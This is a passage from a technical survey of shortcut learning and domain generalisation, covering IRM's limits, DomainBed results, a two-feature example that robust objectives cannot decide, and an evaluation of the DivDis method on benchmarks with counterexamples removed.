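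When that function is linear and the number of environments E is larger than the number of shortcut features, the solution uses only the invariant features, apart from degenerate cases. If E is instead equal or smaller, and the means μ_e are linearly independent, some representation that uses shortcut features satisfies the IRM condition and has a lower loss than the best invariant predictor.

This can happen with two environments and two shortcut features. Suppose the features have means 2y and y in one environment, and y and 2y in the other, each with variance 1. Each feature's link to the label changes between environments, but the sum of the features has mean 3y and variance 2 in both. The best classifier on the sum is therefore the same in both environments, and it is right 98% of the time. A single invariant feature with mean y and variance 1 gives the right label only 84% of the time,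 so IRM favours the shortcut. In a new environment where both means change sign, the classifier on the sum is right 2% of the time. A third training environment with means 3y and y would prevent this, because no weighted sum of the shortcut features has the same link to the label in all three.

By this count, two environments are enough for coloured digits, because colour is the only shortcut feature. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect complex data such as images to have far more shortcut features than there are environments. But the count applies to their model and may not hold elsewhere. Arjovsky and colleagues trained IRM on only three environments in simulated regression problems with ten shortcut features, and in most cases its estimates were orders of magnitude more accurate than those of ERM.

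The guarantee does not hold when the function is non-linear. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the invariant features when an example's shortcut features are close to values typical of the training environments. Otherwise it uses every feature, as ERM would. In high dimensions, almost all training examples are close to these typical values. With 500 shortcut features, the predictor can match the best invariant one on all but about two training examples in ten million, which makes its penalty tiny. In a sufficiently different environment, nearly every example is far from the typical values. If the shortcut correlations are also strongly reversed there, the predictor gets more than about 97% of the examples wrong.

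This proves that a low IRM penalty does not guarantee good performance in new environments, but it does not prove that training would find such a contrived predictor. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) shows a separate failure of IRMv1, the practical version of the penalty. The failure was clearest in coloured-digit experiments that swapped the usual roles, making colour the stable feature and shape the unstable one.

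### Equal tuning on DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed to compare methods for domain generalisation, in which a model learns from several labelled domains and then has to work on a new one without any data from it. One of its seven datasets contains coloured digits and another contains rotated digits. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object, VLCS combines four collections of photographs, and Terra Incognita has wildlife pictures from four camera locations. Office-Home and DomainNet also contain objects in several styles.

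They held out each domain in turn and tried 20 random combinations of settings for every method. They repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, which meant training 45,900 networks. Because the held-out domain supplies no data, choosing among the 20 combinations is itself a difficult problem. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three rules:

- Training-domain validation picks the model with the highest accuracy on held-out pictures from the training domains. It assumes that the new domain is similar to them.
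- Leave-one-domain-out validation trains without one of the training domains, tests on it, and repeats this for each of them. It assumes that the new domain differs from the training domains about as much as they differ from one another.
- Oracle selection uses labelled pictures from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider this a valid way to compare methods, but it gives an idea of how much better selection could help.

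The table gives accuracy in per cent for six of the nine methods. MMD, like CORAL, matches feature distributions across domains. Group DRO here treats each domain as a group.

| Method | Coloured digits, training-domain | Coloured digits, oracle | All seven, training-domain | All seven, leave-one-out | All seven, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 52.0 | 58.5 | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| IRM | 51.8 | 70.2 | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
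| Group DRO | 52.0 | 61.2 | 65.5 | 61.8 | 68.4 |
| CORAL | 51.7 | 57.6 | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| MMD | 51.8 | 63.4 | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 |
| DANN | 51.5 | 58.3 | 66.4 | 61.2 | 68.2 |

Under each rule, no method beat ERM's average by more than one point. ERM also beat the best earlier published results on the four datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared them, including 85.7% against 84.5% on PACS. They attribute ERM's results to a larger network, stronger data augmentation (random crops, flips and colour changes) and careful tuning. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), DomainBed showed that most earlier gains came from inconsistent evaluation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz were more cautious, noting that the same techniques might also improve some rival methods.

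The coloured digits show how much the selection rule matters. The score of 52% is the average of three tests, with accuracies of about 73%, 73% and 10%. When DomainBed holds out the environment where colour is right 90% of the time, colour is right 80% and 10% of the time in the other two. Colour is then almost useless in the pooled data, so ERM learns the shape. The same happens when the 80% environment is held out. Colour is the better predictor in training only when the reversed environment, where it is right 10% of the time, is held out. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports this pattern of high accuracy in two environments and poor accuracy in the reversed one.

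Oracle selection and training-domain validation had the same 20 models to choose from, yet oracle selection raised IRM's accuracy from 51.8% to 70.2%. So some of the IRM networks must have largely ignored colour, and training-domain validation did not select them. This is expected because, when the reversed environment is held out, a colour classifier scores 85% on the validation pictures and a shape classifier scores at most 75%. A method that gives up some accuracy on the training domains to remove a shortcut therefore needs a selection rule that does not favour high training-domain accuracy.

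Even with oracle selection, IRM outperformed ERM only on the coloured digits, and on the other six datasets it averaged 1.8 points less. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that the domains in those six change how the pictures look but probably not how a picture relates to its label. For example, a sketch of a dog is still labelled as a dog. Arjovsky and colleagues had already suggested that ERM has a good chance of success when people label pictures by looking at them, because the relation between picture and label is then stable.

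### Do these benchmarks test for shortcuts?

A shortcut lowers accuracy on a new domain only if its link to the label becomes much weaker there or reverses. If colour had predicted the label correctly 85% of the time in the coloured-digits test environment, the colour classifier, which relies on the shortcut, would have scored ten points higher than the shape classifier.

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that most popular benchmarks have this fault. Across many models, higher accuracy on the source usually goes with higher accuracy on the target, a pattern called accuracy on the line. If the shift made a shortcut harmful, models that used it more would be more accurate on the source and less accurate on the target, which would break the pattern. Salaudeen and colleagues derived conditions under which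 a shift reveals reliance on shortcuts, proved that accuracy on the line disappears under those conditions, and found that most of the leading datasets they audited still show the pattern. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) reports that the audit drew on DomainBed and WILDS, a collection of more realistic shifts. It also repeats their advice against relying on averages over datasets, which can hide large differences.

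The criticism limits DomainBed's main result without overturning it. Well-tuned ERM is a sound choice for recognising objects in a new visual style. But its high average accuracy is poor evidence that IRM cannot remove shortcuts, because six of the seven datasets may have contained no harmful shortcut. *OoD Bench* (2022) supports this reading. It grouped benchmarks by which of two kinds of shift dominated them, and found that methods that did well on one kind had limitations on the other.

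Averaging over a single target domain can also hide a harmful shortcut. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds or thousands of models per dataset and searched for target examples on which models with higher source accuracy did worse. On the Terra Incognita wildlife pictures, the correlation between source and target accuracy was 0.89 over the whole target but −0.77 on a selected subset of up to 1,000 pictures, about 16% of the total. The selected pictures included partly hidden animals and infrared shots, while the excluded ones tended to resemble the training data, with animals in the centre of the frame in daylight.

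The largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower covered about three quarters of a collection of chest X-rays, half of the online comments in CivilComments and 30% of VLCS, but only 6% of PACS.

Because the procedure searches for negative correlations, it could find them by chance. The researchers therefore measured the correlations on models not used in the search. Random subsets kept a strong positive correlation, and the most frequently misclassified examples had a weak one, so the selected pictures were not simply the hardest. But a negative correlation does not prove that a shortcut caused it. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) presents theory and experiments in which wrong labels, combined with irrelevant features, also produce a negative correlation.

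### Comparisons with large pretrained models

Pretraining on huge image datasets makes domain generalisation harder to measure, because the test domain may resemble some of the pretraining data. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) criticises DomainBed's protocol for not addressing how pretrained weights could leak information about the test domain.

*Is Large-scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* examines whether recent gains come from better methods or stronger pretraining. The researchers divided DomainBed's pictures by how closely a pretrained model already matched each one to its class name. Current methods sometimes did better on well-matched pictures than a model trained on the target domain. All methods performed poorly on the other pictures, and recent methods did no better there than older ones. Much of the progress on DomainBed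 since 2020 therefore seems to come from pretraining.

Fine-tuning can reduce large models' reliance on shortcuts. For *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), researchers fine-tuned two models that answer questions about pictures, Llama 3.2 with 11 billion parameters and Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion. They varied the share of training examples containing a misleading correlation from 0 to 100%, then tested the models on types of correlation that were absent from training. As the share rose, both models became more accurate on these unseen types but less accurate on ordinary examples.

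IRM still has a small advantage over ERM on coloured digits in recent tests. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026), IRM scored 72.0% with 500 training examples, ERM 69.0% and a greyscale network 82.0%. With 2,000 examples, IRM scored 91.0%, ERM 90.0% and the greyscale network 93.0%. The paper attributes success on such data to a shortcut that is simple and shifts strongly between environments. The subtler shifts in DomainBed may not meet these conditions.

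*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) extended DomainBed to text classification and to shifts that do make a shortcut harmful. For example, if one of two hospitals supplied mostly clinical notes that mention drug abuse, a model can learn to recognise that hospital's writing style and use it to predict the label. When the hospital later supplies ordinary notes, the model overestimates drug abuse there. Tan and colleagues implemented 19 algorithms, including IRM, group DRO and DANN, and could set the strength of the link between hospital and label separately for training and testing. Both ERM and oracle selection failed under these shifts. Removing the link from the training data remained a strong baseline, but this requires notes with both labels from each hospital.

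## A two-feature example that no robust objective can decide

We can build a complete correlation from examples with only two numbers each, and calculate exactly how each method scores the competing rules. ERM, group DRO, domain-adversarial training (DANN) and invariant risk minimisation (IRM) all score the intended rule and the shortcut equally. They do so because of a symmetry in the data, which also prevents many other objectives from distinguishing the two rules.

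### Four quadrants, two of them empty

Lee and colleagues use this problem as the first test of their method. Each input is a point (x₁, x₂) in a square that runs from −1 to 1 in both directions. Half of the labelled source points lie in the upper-left quadrant and have label 0, and the other half lie in the lower-right quadrant and have label 1. A learner can therefore predict every source label from x₁ alone, by answering 1 when x₁ is positive, or from x₂ alone, by answering 1 when x₂ is negative.

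The target points are spread evenly over all four quadrants, and their labels depend only on x₁. The x₁ rule classifies every point correctly, while the x₂ rule misclassifies the half that lie in the upper-right and lower-left quadrants. If the target consisted of those two quadrants alone, the x₂ rule would misclassify every point.

Many other rules also fit the source. One, with a diagonal boundary, predicts 1 whenever x₁ is greater than x₂. It is wrong on half of each quadrant with no source data, so its target error is 25%. Lee and colleagues describe this rule as the simplest function that existing methods learn.

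### The score each objective gives

Suppose a rule outputs the score t when it predicts label 1 and −t when it predicts label 0. The logistic loss on a correctly classified point is ln(1 + e^(−t)), which is 0.31 for t = 1 and 0.00005 for t = 10. The x₁ and x₂ rules classify every source point correctly, so their ERM losses are equal at any t and approach zero as t grows.

For group DRO, each group is a combination of the label and the sign of x₂. Two of the four groups are empty and contribute no loss, so the worst-group loss depends only on the two groups that both rules classify perfectly. With examples from all four groups, the same objective would favour the x₁ rule, because the x₂ rule misclassifies every example in the two missing groups. Adding an allowance for small groups doesn't help, because the allowance is the same whichever rule the model uses.

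The people who define these groups have already decided that x₂ is the shortcut. Group DRO cannot use that knowledge here, but those people could use it by deleting x₂ from the inputs, as with the greyscale digits.

DANN also uses the unlabelled target points. In both domains, x₁ and x₂ are each spread evenly between −1 and 1. A representation that keeps only one of them is therefore perfectly invariant, and a classifier can predict every source label from it. A representation that keeps both is not invariant. A domain classifier that labels the two quadrants without source points "target" and the other two "source" would misclassify only a quarter of an even mix of source and target points, which corresponds to a distance of 0.5 between the domains. DANN thus penalises a network for keeping both features, but does not favour discarding one over the other.

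IRM needs at least two training environments. Suppose one has points near the centre of the square and the other has points near the corners, all in the same two quadrants. The derivative in the IRMv1 penalty is −t/(1 + e^t), which is −0.27 for t = 1 and −0.0005 for t = 10. Within each environment it is the same for both rules, so no penalty strength λ separates the rules.

The table gives the values that the two rules approach as t grows.

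| Quantity | x₁ rule | x₂ rule |
|---|---|---|
| ERM: average source loss | 0 | 0 |
| Group DRO: highest loss in any group with examples | 0 | 0 |
| DANN: source loss, and distance between domains | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| IRM: source loss plus penalty | 0 | 0 |
| Target error | 0% | 50% |

These ties all follow from a symmetry. Reflecting the square in the line from its upper-left to its lower-right corner moves the point (x₁, x₂) to (−x₂, −x₁). The two quadrants with source points stay in place and the other two swap. The reflection leaves the distributions of the labelled source and the unlabelled target unchanged, but it turns the x₁ rule into the x₂ rule. Any objective that depends only on these distributions and treats the two coordinates alike must therefore give both rules the same value.

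### What the data leave undetermined

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the distribution of the observed data determines it. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, call two versions of a model observationally equivalent if they produce the same training distributions. A learner that receives the same data in two situations must respond to both in the same way, so it can be guaranteed to succeed only if one response works in both.

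In the quadrant problem, the target labels could follow x₁ or x₂, and the source data and unlabelled target points are the same in either case. In the two quadrants without source points, the correct labels in the two cases are opposite, so any prediction there is right in one case and wrong in the other. Those quadrants hold half of the target, so a predictor's errors in the two cases add up to at least 50%, and its error is at least 25% in one of them. The diagonal rule has an error of 25% in both cases, so no predictor has a lower worst-case error.

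Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) prove general results of this kind in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*. A learner, in their sense, is any procedure that turns labelled source examples and unlabelled target examples into a classifier. In one construction, the inputs are points on a line. The source points are the odd multiples of a small step, all labelled 0, and the target points are the even multiples, labelled either all 0 or all 1. Any classifier's target errors under the two labellings sum to 1. So for any learner and any sample sizes, one of the two labellings gives a target error of at least one half with probability at least one half.

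Points from the two domains alternate so closely that the distance between the domains, measured with intervals, is almost zero. So even very similar domains don't guarantee success. The construction also satisfies covariate shift, the assumption that the same input has the same label in both domains, because no input occurs in both.

The quadrant problem is like another of their constructions, in which some classifier is accurate in both domains but the domains are far apart. Under the bound behind DANN, the target error is at most the source error plus the distance D plus the best joint error J. The table applies this bound to the problem for three representations when the labels follow x₁.

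| Representation | Source error | D | J | Bound on target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both coordinates | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| x₁ only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₂ only | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Discarding x₁ reduces the distance D to zero but raises J, which the learner cannot measure, by the same amount. Ben-David and colleagues conclude that a guarantee requires both D and J to be small. When both are small, plain ERM has that guarantee.

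They also compare two tasks that differ only in their target labels. With one parameter set to 0.1, the source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 everywhere else. The target inputs lie between 0.9 and 1. The classifier must predict 1 below some threshold and 0 above it. ERM puts the threshold at 0.7 and misclassifies 10% of the source. Reweighting the source to resemble the target moves the threshold to 1. This lowers the target error from 100% to zero if the target labels are all 1, but raises it from zero to 100% if they are all 0. The unlabelled target points have the same distribution in both tasks, so they cannot show whether reweighting will help.

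A later paper, *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, shows that even under covariate shift, such guarantees require either strong prior knowledge of the task or impractically large training samples. In the quadrant problem, no sample is large enough because the correlation is perfect.

### Alignment can decide for an irrelevant reason

DANN favours neither feature in the quadrant problem because positive and negative values are equally common in both domains. When they are not equally common, it can favour one feature. Let c be the intended feature and s the shortcut, each either 0 or 1. For example, c could record whether an animal is a camel rather than a cow, and s whether it stands on sand. In the source, c and s are always equal, and each is 1 in half of the examples. In the target, they are independent.

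Suppose that half of the target animals are camels but 80% of the target pictures show sand. A representation that keeps only c has the same distribution in both domains. If it keeps only s, the distance between the domains is 0.3, and a domain classifier can use the extra sand to tell them apart. DANN therefore favours c, which is correct. If instead 80% of the target animals are camels and half of the pictures show sand, the two distances swap and DANN favours s.

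| Camels in the target | Sand in the target | Distance using c | Distance using s | Feature favoured | Its target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 0 | 0.3 | c | 0% |
| 80% | 50% | 0.3 | 0 | s | 50% |

Both features allow a source loss of almost zero, so the choice between them depends on the domain loss. With the best domain classifier, this loss is 1.386 for the aligned feature and 1.285 for the other. At λ = 1, the DANN objective therefore favours the aligned feature by 0.10, a small difference that a strong simplicity bias could outweigh in a real network.

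The domain loss depends on how often each feature occurs, not on how it relates to the label. In this example, preferring the aligned feature means assuming that the proportion of camels is the same in the source and the target. A developer may have good reason to assume this, for instance if both sets of photographs come from the same herd, and alignment then uses information about the task. Without such a reason, DANN may rely on the right feature only because the amount of sand happened to change and the proportion of camels did not.

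With the true target labels, matching the domains class by class would identify the intended feature in the quadrant problem. Among points with label 1, x₁ lies between 0 and 1 in both domains, while x₂ is always negative in the source and positive half the time in the target. But if the model labels the target points using the x₂ rule, x₂ appears to match perfectly.

### Whether learning one function is the mistake

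Lee and colleagues write that "by nature of learning only one function", robust methods cannot resolve a true ambiguity. The quadrant problem supports their prediction that these methods fail under a complete correlation, but for a different reason, which is that the methods lack the information to separate the x₁ rule from the x₂ rule. A learner that had found both rules could not choose between them using the same data either.

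A classifier in use also has to give one answer for each input. Like the robust methods, Lee and colleagues' method ends with a single predictor, but that predictor is chosen with a few target labels. The difference in what the methods can achieve therefore comes partly from those labels.

Finding several rules first still helps, because the points where they disagree reveal the ambiguity and show which labels would resolve it. One label from the upper-right quadrant is enough to choose between the x₁ rule and the x₂ rule. The two rules disagree on half of the target, so one random label settles the choice with a probability of 50%, and five random labels do so with a probability of 97%. If the rules disagreed on only 5% of the target, finding one informative example would take 20 random labels on average.

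A label is also more useful when the candidate classifiers are already trained. Suppose the learner receives the target point (0.3, 0.6) with its correct label, 1. This rules out the x₂ rule and the diagonal rule, so a learner choosing between the x₁ and x₂ rules would pick the x₁ rule and make no errors on the target. A single linear classifier retrained with this point only has to tilt its boundary far enough to classify the point correctly. It could end up predicting 1 whenever x₁ is greater than 0.49 times x₂, which still gets about 12% of the target wrong. Choosing from a list has this advantage only if the list contains the right rule.

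Lee and colleagues also appeal to the maximum entropy principle, under which belief should be spread over all the possibilities that fit the information. But a single predictor can represent this spread. If the x₁ and x₂ rules each get a weight of one half, their average gives label 1 a probability of 50% in the two quadrants without source points and is confident elsewhere. This average classifies the disputed points no better than chance, but its probabilities show which predictions are unreliable.

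Kostin and colleagues develop this idea for linear prediction of a numerical outcome. They consider every version of the model that fits the training environments. For each predictor, they find the highest error it could have under any of these versions and any permitted shift, and they choose the single predictor for which this error is lowest.

A case with one feature shows how this works. Suppose that the feature's true effect on the outcome could be anything from −1 to 1, because the feature never shifted between training environments. Ordinary regression gives a coefficient of 0.5, but some of that may come from a hidden common cause. Let b be the coefficient that the predictor uses, and let γ be the mean square of the shift in the feature at test time. If the feature has a variance of 1 in training, then apart from a constant the worst-case error is

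γ(1 + |b|)² + (b − 0.5)²

The first term is the loss when the true effect is as far from b as possible. The second is the penalty for moving away from the best fit to the training data. The best b falls from 0.5 with no shift to 0.2 at γ = 0.25, and is zero once γ reaches 0.5, so the predictor relies less on the feature as the possible shift grows and eventually ignores it. Kostin and colleagues describe this as abstaining in the directions that training left undetermined.

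They tested the approach on single-cell measurements of gene activity. Each of the 28 problems was to predict one gene's activity from that of three others. The training data combined ordinary cells with cells in which one of the three predictor genes had been knocked out, and the test data included varying shares of cells with a different gene knocked out. When the test data contained no new knockouts, two existing robust methods did best. As the share of new knockouts grew, those methods did increasingly poorly, and the predictor that allowed for the ambiguity generalised better.

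This is evidence that a method can handle ambiguity even if it returns only one function. However, the developers have to supply limits on the size of the unknown effect and on the possible shifts for the calculation to work. The exact results also apply only to the linear model. For image classifiers with an unknown number of possible shortcuts, it would be hard to list every explanation that fits the data.

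### What breaks the tie

Even when several classifiers achieve the same objective value, a training run produces only one of them. Which one depends on the details of the model and the training procedure. For example, simplicity bias led the networks of Shah and colleagues to classify images by their digits instead of their vehicles, although either predicted every label.

Many linear training methods also tend towards the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. Suppose the training data consist of just two points, at the centres of the upper-left and lower-right quadrants. The widest-margin boundary is then the diagonal, which has a target error of 25%. If someone records x₂ in smaller units, so that its values are ten times as large, the boundary tilts until the classifier uses almost nothing but x₂, and the target error rises to 49.75%. Recording x₁ in the smaller units instead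 reduces the error to 0.25%. The source labels and the information about which feature is intended are the same in all three cases.

Pretraining can have a similar effect, since it determines which features a network can already compute when training on the task begins. A network that has learned to distinguish many animals on varied backgrounds may be able to use an animal's shape more easily than the background. That bias would help with labelling cows and camels, but not with labelling landscapes.

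Small imperfections in the source data can also make the shortcut fit better than the correct rule. Lee and colleagues added noise to x₁ in a version of the quadrant problem, so the x₁ rule makes some errors on the source data. The x₂ rule then has the lower source error, and minimising that error favours the wrong rule.

Relying on such a bias can be reasonable if little depends on the choice or if independent evidence supports it. When two rules disagree on 1% of the target and one of them is always right, choosing the wrong one lowers accuracy by only 1 percentage point, compared with 50 in the quadrant problem. If an expert is 90% sure that x₁ is the intended feature, the x₁ rule has an expected error of 5%, compared with 25% for the diagonal. The x₁ rule is better on average whenever the expert's confidence is above 50%, although the diagonal still has the lower worst-case error. If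 mistakes would do serious harm, it may be better to withhold predictions in the disputed quadrants until someone can label a few points there.

Ben-David and colleagues suggest a useful standard for such assumptions, which is that an expert in the subject should be able to judge whether they hold. A zoologist can judge whether a cow standing on sand is still a cow, or whether two reserves have similar proportions of each animal. A zoologist would find it much harder to say whether the correct feature is the one with the larger numerical range or the one that a network learns first.

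## Benchmarks with every counterexample removed

After the quadrant problem, Lee and colleagues tested real benchmarks with every counterexample deleted from the training data. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 7.0% for ERM, 26.5% for Just Train Twice (JTT), 47.1% for group DRO and 82.4% for their own method, Diversify and Disambiguate (DivDis). These scores fit their prediction that existing robust methods fail under a complete correlation. But DivDis also trained on unlabelled target images, which the other three methods did not.

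### The altered datasets

Without its 240 counterexamples, Waterbirds contains only landbirds on land and waterbirds on water. For CelebA, Lee and colleagues built four new tasks from pairs of attributes other than hair colour. In the first, the model has to tell whether a person's mouth is slightly open, and whether the person wears lipstick perfectly predicts the answer in the training data.

They altered MultiNLI in the same way, but its shortcut, whether a negation word is present, has only two values and so cannot determine all three labels. A model still has to learn something else about the sentences to fit the training data.

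The target data kept all their groups. DivDis trained on each benchmark's original validation set without its labels. For Waterbirds, this set included 599 counterexamples, about half of the validation pictures, with no labels for the type of bird.

### Heads that give independent answers

DivDis trains one network with several output layers, called heads. The heads share the layers that extract features, but each makes its own prediction. Lee and colleagues used two heads in most experiments. Training minimises

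Σᵢ L(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ_{i≠j} I(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ K(fᵢ)

where fᵢ is head i. L is the ordinary loss on the labelled source data, which makes every head fit the training labels. I is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled target data, and K penalises a head for predicting the labels in implausible proportions there. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties.

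Mutual information measures how much one prediction reveals about another. If p(a, b) is the share of target examples on which the first head predicts a and the second predicts b, it is

I = Σ p(a, b) ln[ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

It is zero when the predictions are statistically independent. The table shows its value in the quadrant problem when the first head uses the x₁ rule.

| Second head | Share of target on which the heads agree | Mutual information |
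|---|---|---|
| x₁ rule | 100% | 0.69 |
| Opposite of the x₁ rule | 0% | 0.69 |
| Diagonal rule | 75% | 0.13 |
| x₂ rule | 50% | 0 |
| Label 1 everywhere | 50% | 0 |

The second row shows why Lee and colleagues ask for independence rather than opposite answers. A head that reverses every answer of another disagrees with it completely but relies on the same feature. The source loss would rule out the reversed rule in this example, but if target inputs look different from source inputs, a flexible network could fit the source and reverse its answers only on the target. The mutual-information penalty is as large for a reversed copy as for an exact one. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, prove that independence recovers the x₁ rule here when the first head has learned the x₂ rule, because the two rules disagree on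 exactly half of the target.

The last row shows why the third term, K, is needed. A head that gives every target example the same label has zero mutual information with the other head. K compares the head's label proportions with those the developers expect in the target, which by default are the proportions in the source. If they expect an even split, a head that always predicts 1 incurs a penalty of 0.69. Adding K raised worst-group accuracy from 77.5% to 82.4% on the altered Waterbirds data and from 67.6% to 71.5% on MultiNLI, but made almost no difference on two of the CelebA tasks. The expected proportions need not be exact, since a setting of 0.1 still gave close to 80% on standard Waterbirds.

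In the quadrant problem, the two heads at first resembled the ERM solution. After about 100 training steps, their mutual information fell and their boundaries moved apart, until one followed x₁ and the other x₂. When Lee and colleagues used 20 linear heads, the boundaries spanned the range of lines that fit the source data. Each training step needs one batch of source examples and one of target examples, so it takes about twice the time and memory of an ERM step.

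### Choosing a head

Training produces several classifiers, called heads, that fit the source data about equally well. Lee and colleagues propose three ways to choose between them. Their default, active querying, ranks the target pictures by how much the heads' predictions differ. If one head gives a picture a 98% probability of showing a waterbird and another gives it 3%, the picture ranks near the top. Someone labels the 16 highest-ranked pictures, and the head that classifies the most of them correctly becomes the final model.

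Random querying labels a random sample instead. Someone can prepare these labels before training, but many will be for pictures on which the heads agree. Lee and colleagues prove that, with N heads,

2 ln(2N/δ) / Δ²

random labels are enough to find the best head with probability at least 1 − δ, where Δ is the difference in target error between the best head and the second best. For two heads and a probability of 95%, that is about 35 labels if the errors differ by 50 percentage points, and about 880 if they differ by 10. The bound is cautious, since five random labels are usually enough in the quadrant problem.

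The third way needs no target labels. A person looks at heatmaps showing which image regions each head uses for its predictions on source pictures, then picks the head that uses the right region. Like deleting x₂ from the inputs, this only works if the person already knows which feature is intended.

### Worst-group accuracy without counterexamples

The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. For the CelebA tasks, it names the label first and the shortcut second.

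| Task | ERM | JTT | Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 7.0 | 26.5 | 47.1 | 82.4 |
| CelebA: open mouth, lipstick | 57.0 | 51.2 | 59.3 | 85.6 |
| CelebA: attractive, smiling | 41.1 | 59.8 | 61.3 | 68.5 |
| CelebA: wavy hair, high cheekbones | 71.9 | – | 83.7 | 67.1 |
| CelebA: heavy make-up, big lips | 23.0 | – | 21.7 | 73.5 |
| MultiNLI | 22.8 | 40.5 | 39.8 | 71.5 |

Lee and colleagues report two conflicting sets of JTT scores for the first two CelebA tasks. The table uses the set they report alongside Waterbirds and MultiNLI, and omits the two scores that appear only in the other set.

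On Waterbirds, all three existing methods did worse than random guessing, which would get half of every group right. DivDis scored highest on five of the six tasks. On the sixth, wavy hair, group DRO beat it by 16.6 points and even ERM did better. The training data for that task also contained no counterexamples, so the labels did not favour wavy hair over high cheekbones. Wavy hair may have been easier for these networks to learn, in which case simplicity bias would have favoured the intended feature.

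Lee and colleagues also tested whether two functions are enough. Two networks trained independently on the altered Waterbirds data had a worst-group accuracy of 34.8% as an ensemble, and the better of the two, chosen using target labels, had 36.0%. They also reimplemented an earlier diversification method, which makes networks respond to different parts of the input, and it gave 33.4%. So learning several functions did not help much unless they also differed on the target, which DivDis ensured with the unlabelled pictures.

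DivDis is also sensitive to the choice of pretrained network. When Benoit and colleagues ran it on the same altered Waterbirds data with their second-best network, worst-group accuracy was only 49.4%, even though they assumed a perfect choice between the heads. With five heads, it was 48.4%.

### How fair the comparison is

Lee and colleagues call ERM, JTT and group DRO a "naïve point of comparison" and say they expected these methods to fail. JTT and group DRO give more weight to counterexamples, and the training data contained none. Neither method used the unlabelled target data, so the 35-point lead over group DRO measures the combined value of the unlabelled pictures, the 16 target labels and the diversification.

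The ERM score of 7.0% also seems unusually low. Kirichenko and colleagues trained ordinary networks on Waterbirds without counterexamples in two experiments and got 38.4% and 31.9%. Lee and colleagues' own ensemble of ordinary networks scored 34.8%. Training settings can produce gaps of this size. On standard Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues' ERM networks ranged from 24.1% to 76.5% across eight combinations of settings. A typical ERM score on the altered data may therefore be above 30%, which is still far below DivDis's score.

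A fairer comparison is with methods that use the same number of target labels. Lee and colleagues compared DivDis with two such methods on Waterbirds and the first kind of altered CelebA data, using between 4 and 128 labels. One method added the labelled counterexamples to the source data and trained with ERM. The other, deep feature reweighting (DFR), refitted the last layer to a balanced set of labelled target examples. DivDis with 4 labels did better than either method with 128. It also needed fewer labels than they did when it chose its labels at random, so active querying does not account for the whole difference.

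A likely reason, as in the quadrant problem, is that DivDis needs labels only to identify the better of two finished classifiers. DFR has to estimate a whole new layer, which receives 2,048 features in the ResNet-50 that Kirichenko and colleagues used. But DivDis also had an advantage in this comparison, because neither rival used the unlabelled target pictures. A stricter test of Lee and colleagues' argument would give both the unlabelled pictures and the labels to a method that learns only one function.

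Refitting the last layer can work very well when more labels are available. Kirichenko and colleagues took a network trained on Waterbirds without counterexamples and fitted new last layers to balanced samples of 224 pictures, half of them counterexamples. Averaging ten such fits raised worst-group accuracy from 31.9% to 89.9%. DivDis reached 82.4% with far fewer labelled counterexamples, but the two papers used different networks.

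Ordinary training kept the intended feature, as it had on standard Waterbirds. A network trained without counterexamples scored 94% on birds against a plain grey background, but 38.4% on the original test pictures. These networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, which probably supplied many of the features. On standard Waterbirds, DFR reached 92.9% with that pretraining and only 53.9% without it. On Waterbirds, then, a few hundred suitable labels can correct a single pretrained network that learned from ambiguous data.

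### Why group DRO still scored higher than ERM

Group DRO scored 40 points higher than ERM on Waterbirds even though it had no counterexamples to weight. Lee and colleagues do not test why, so any explanation is conjecture.

The gain may have come from balancing the classes. With two groups empty, the remaining groups are the two classes, and landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one. An ordinary network may call a bird a landbird when the bird and the background point to different labels, which would make waterbirds on land the worst group. Extra weight on waterbirds would shift some of those predictions to waterbird. However, LaBonte (2024) reports in *The Group Robustness is in the Details* that two common ways of balancing classes can lower worst-group accuracy as training continues, until it is no better than without balancing. Class balancing alone would therefore not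 reliably produce such a large gain.

The average scores suggest another explanation, that group DRO's worst-group score was close to 50% because the network was close to guessing, not because it had learned to recognise birds. Group DRO's average accuracy on Waterbirds was 55.6%, lower than ERM's 60.5%. Half of the test birds appear on the matching background. Since every group scored at least 47.1%, accuracy on that half was at most 2 × 55.6 − 47.1 = 64.1%. So group DRO did poorly even on the kinds of picture it had trained on. Strong regularisation or very early stopping could produce such a network.

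That explanation does not fit MultiNLI, where group DRO improved the worst group's score and also raised average accuracy from 53.2% to 79.1%. Group DRO's advantage is also inconsistent, since on two of the four CelebA tasks its worst-group score was within about two points of ERM's.

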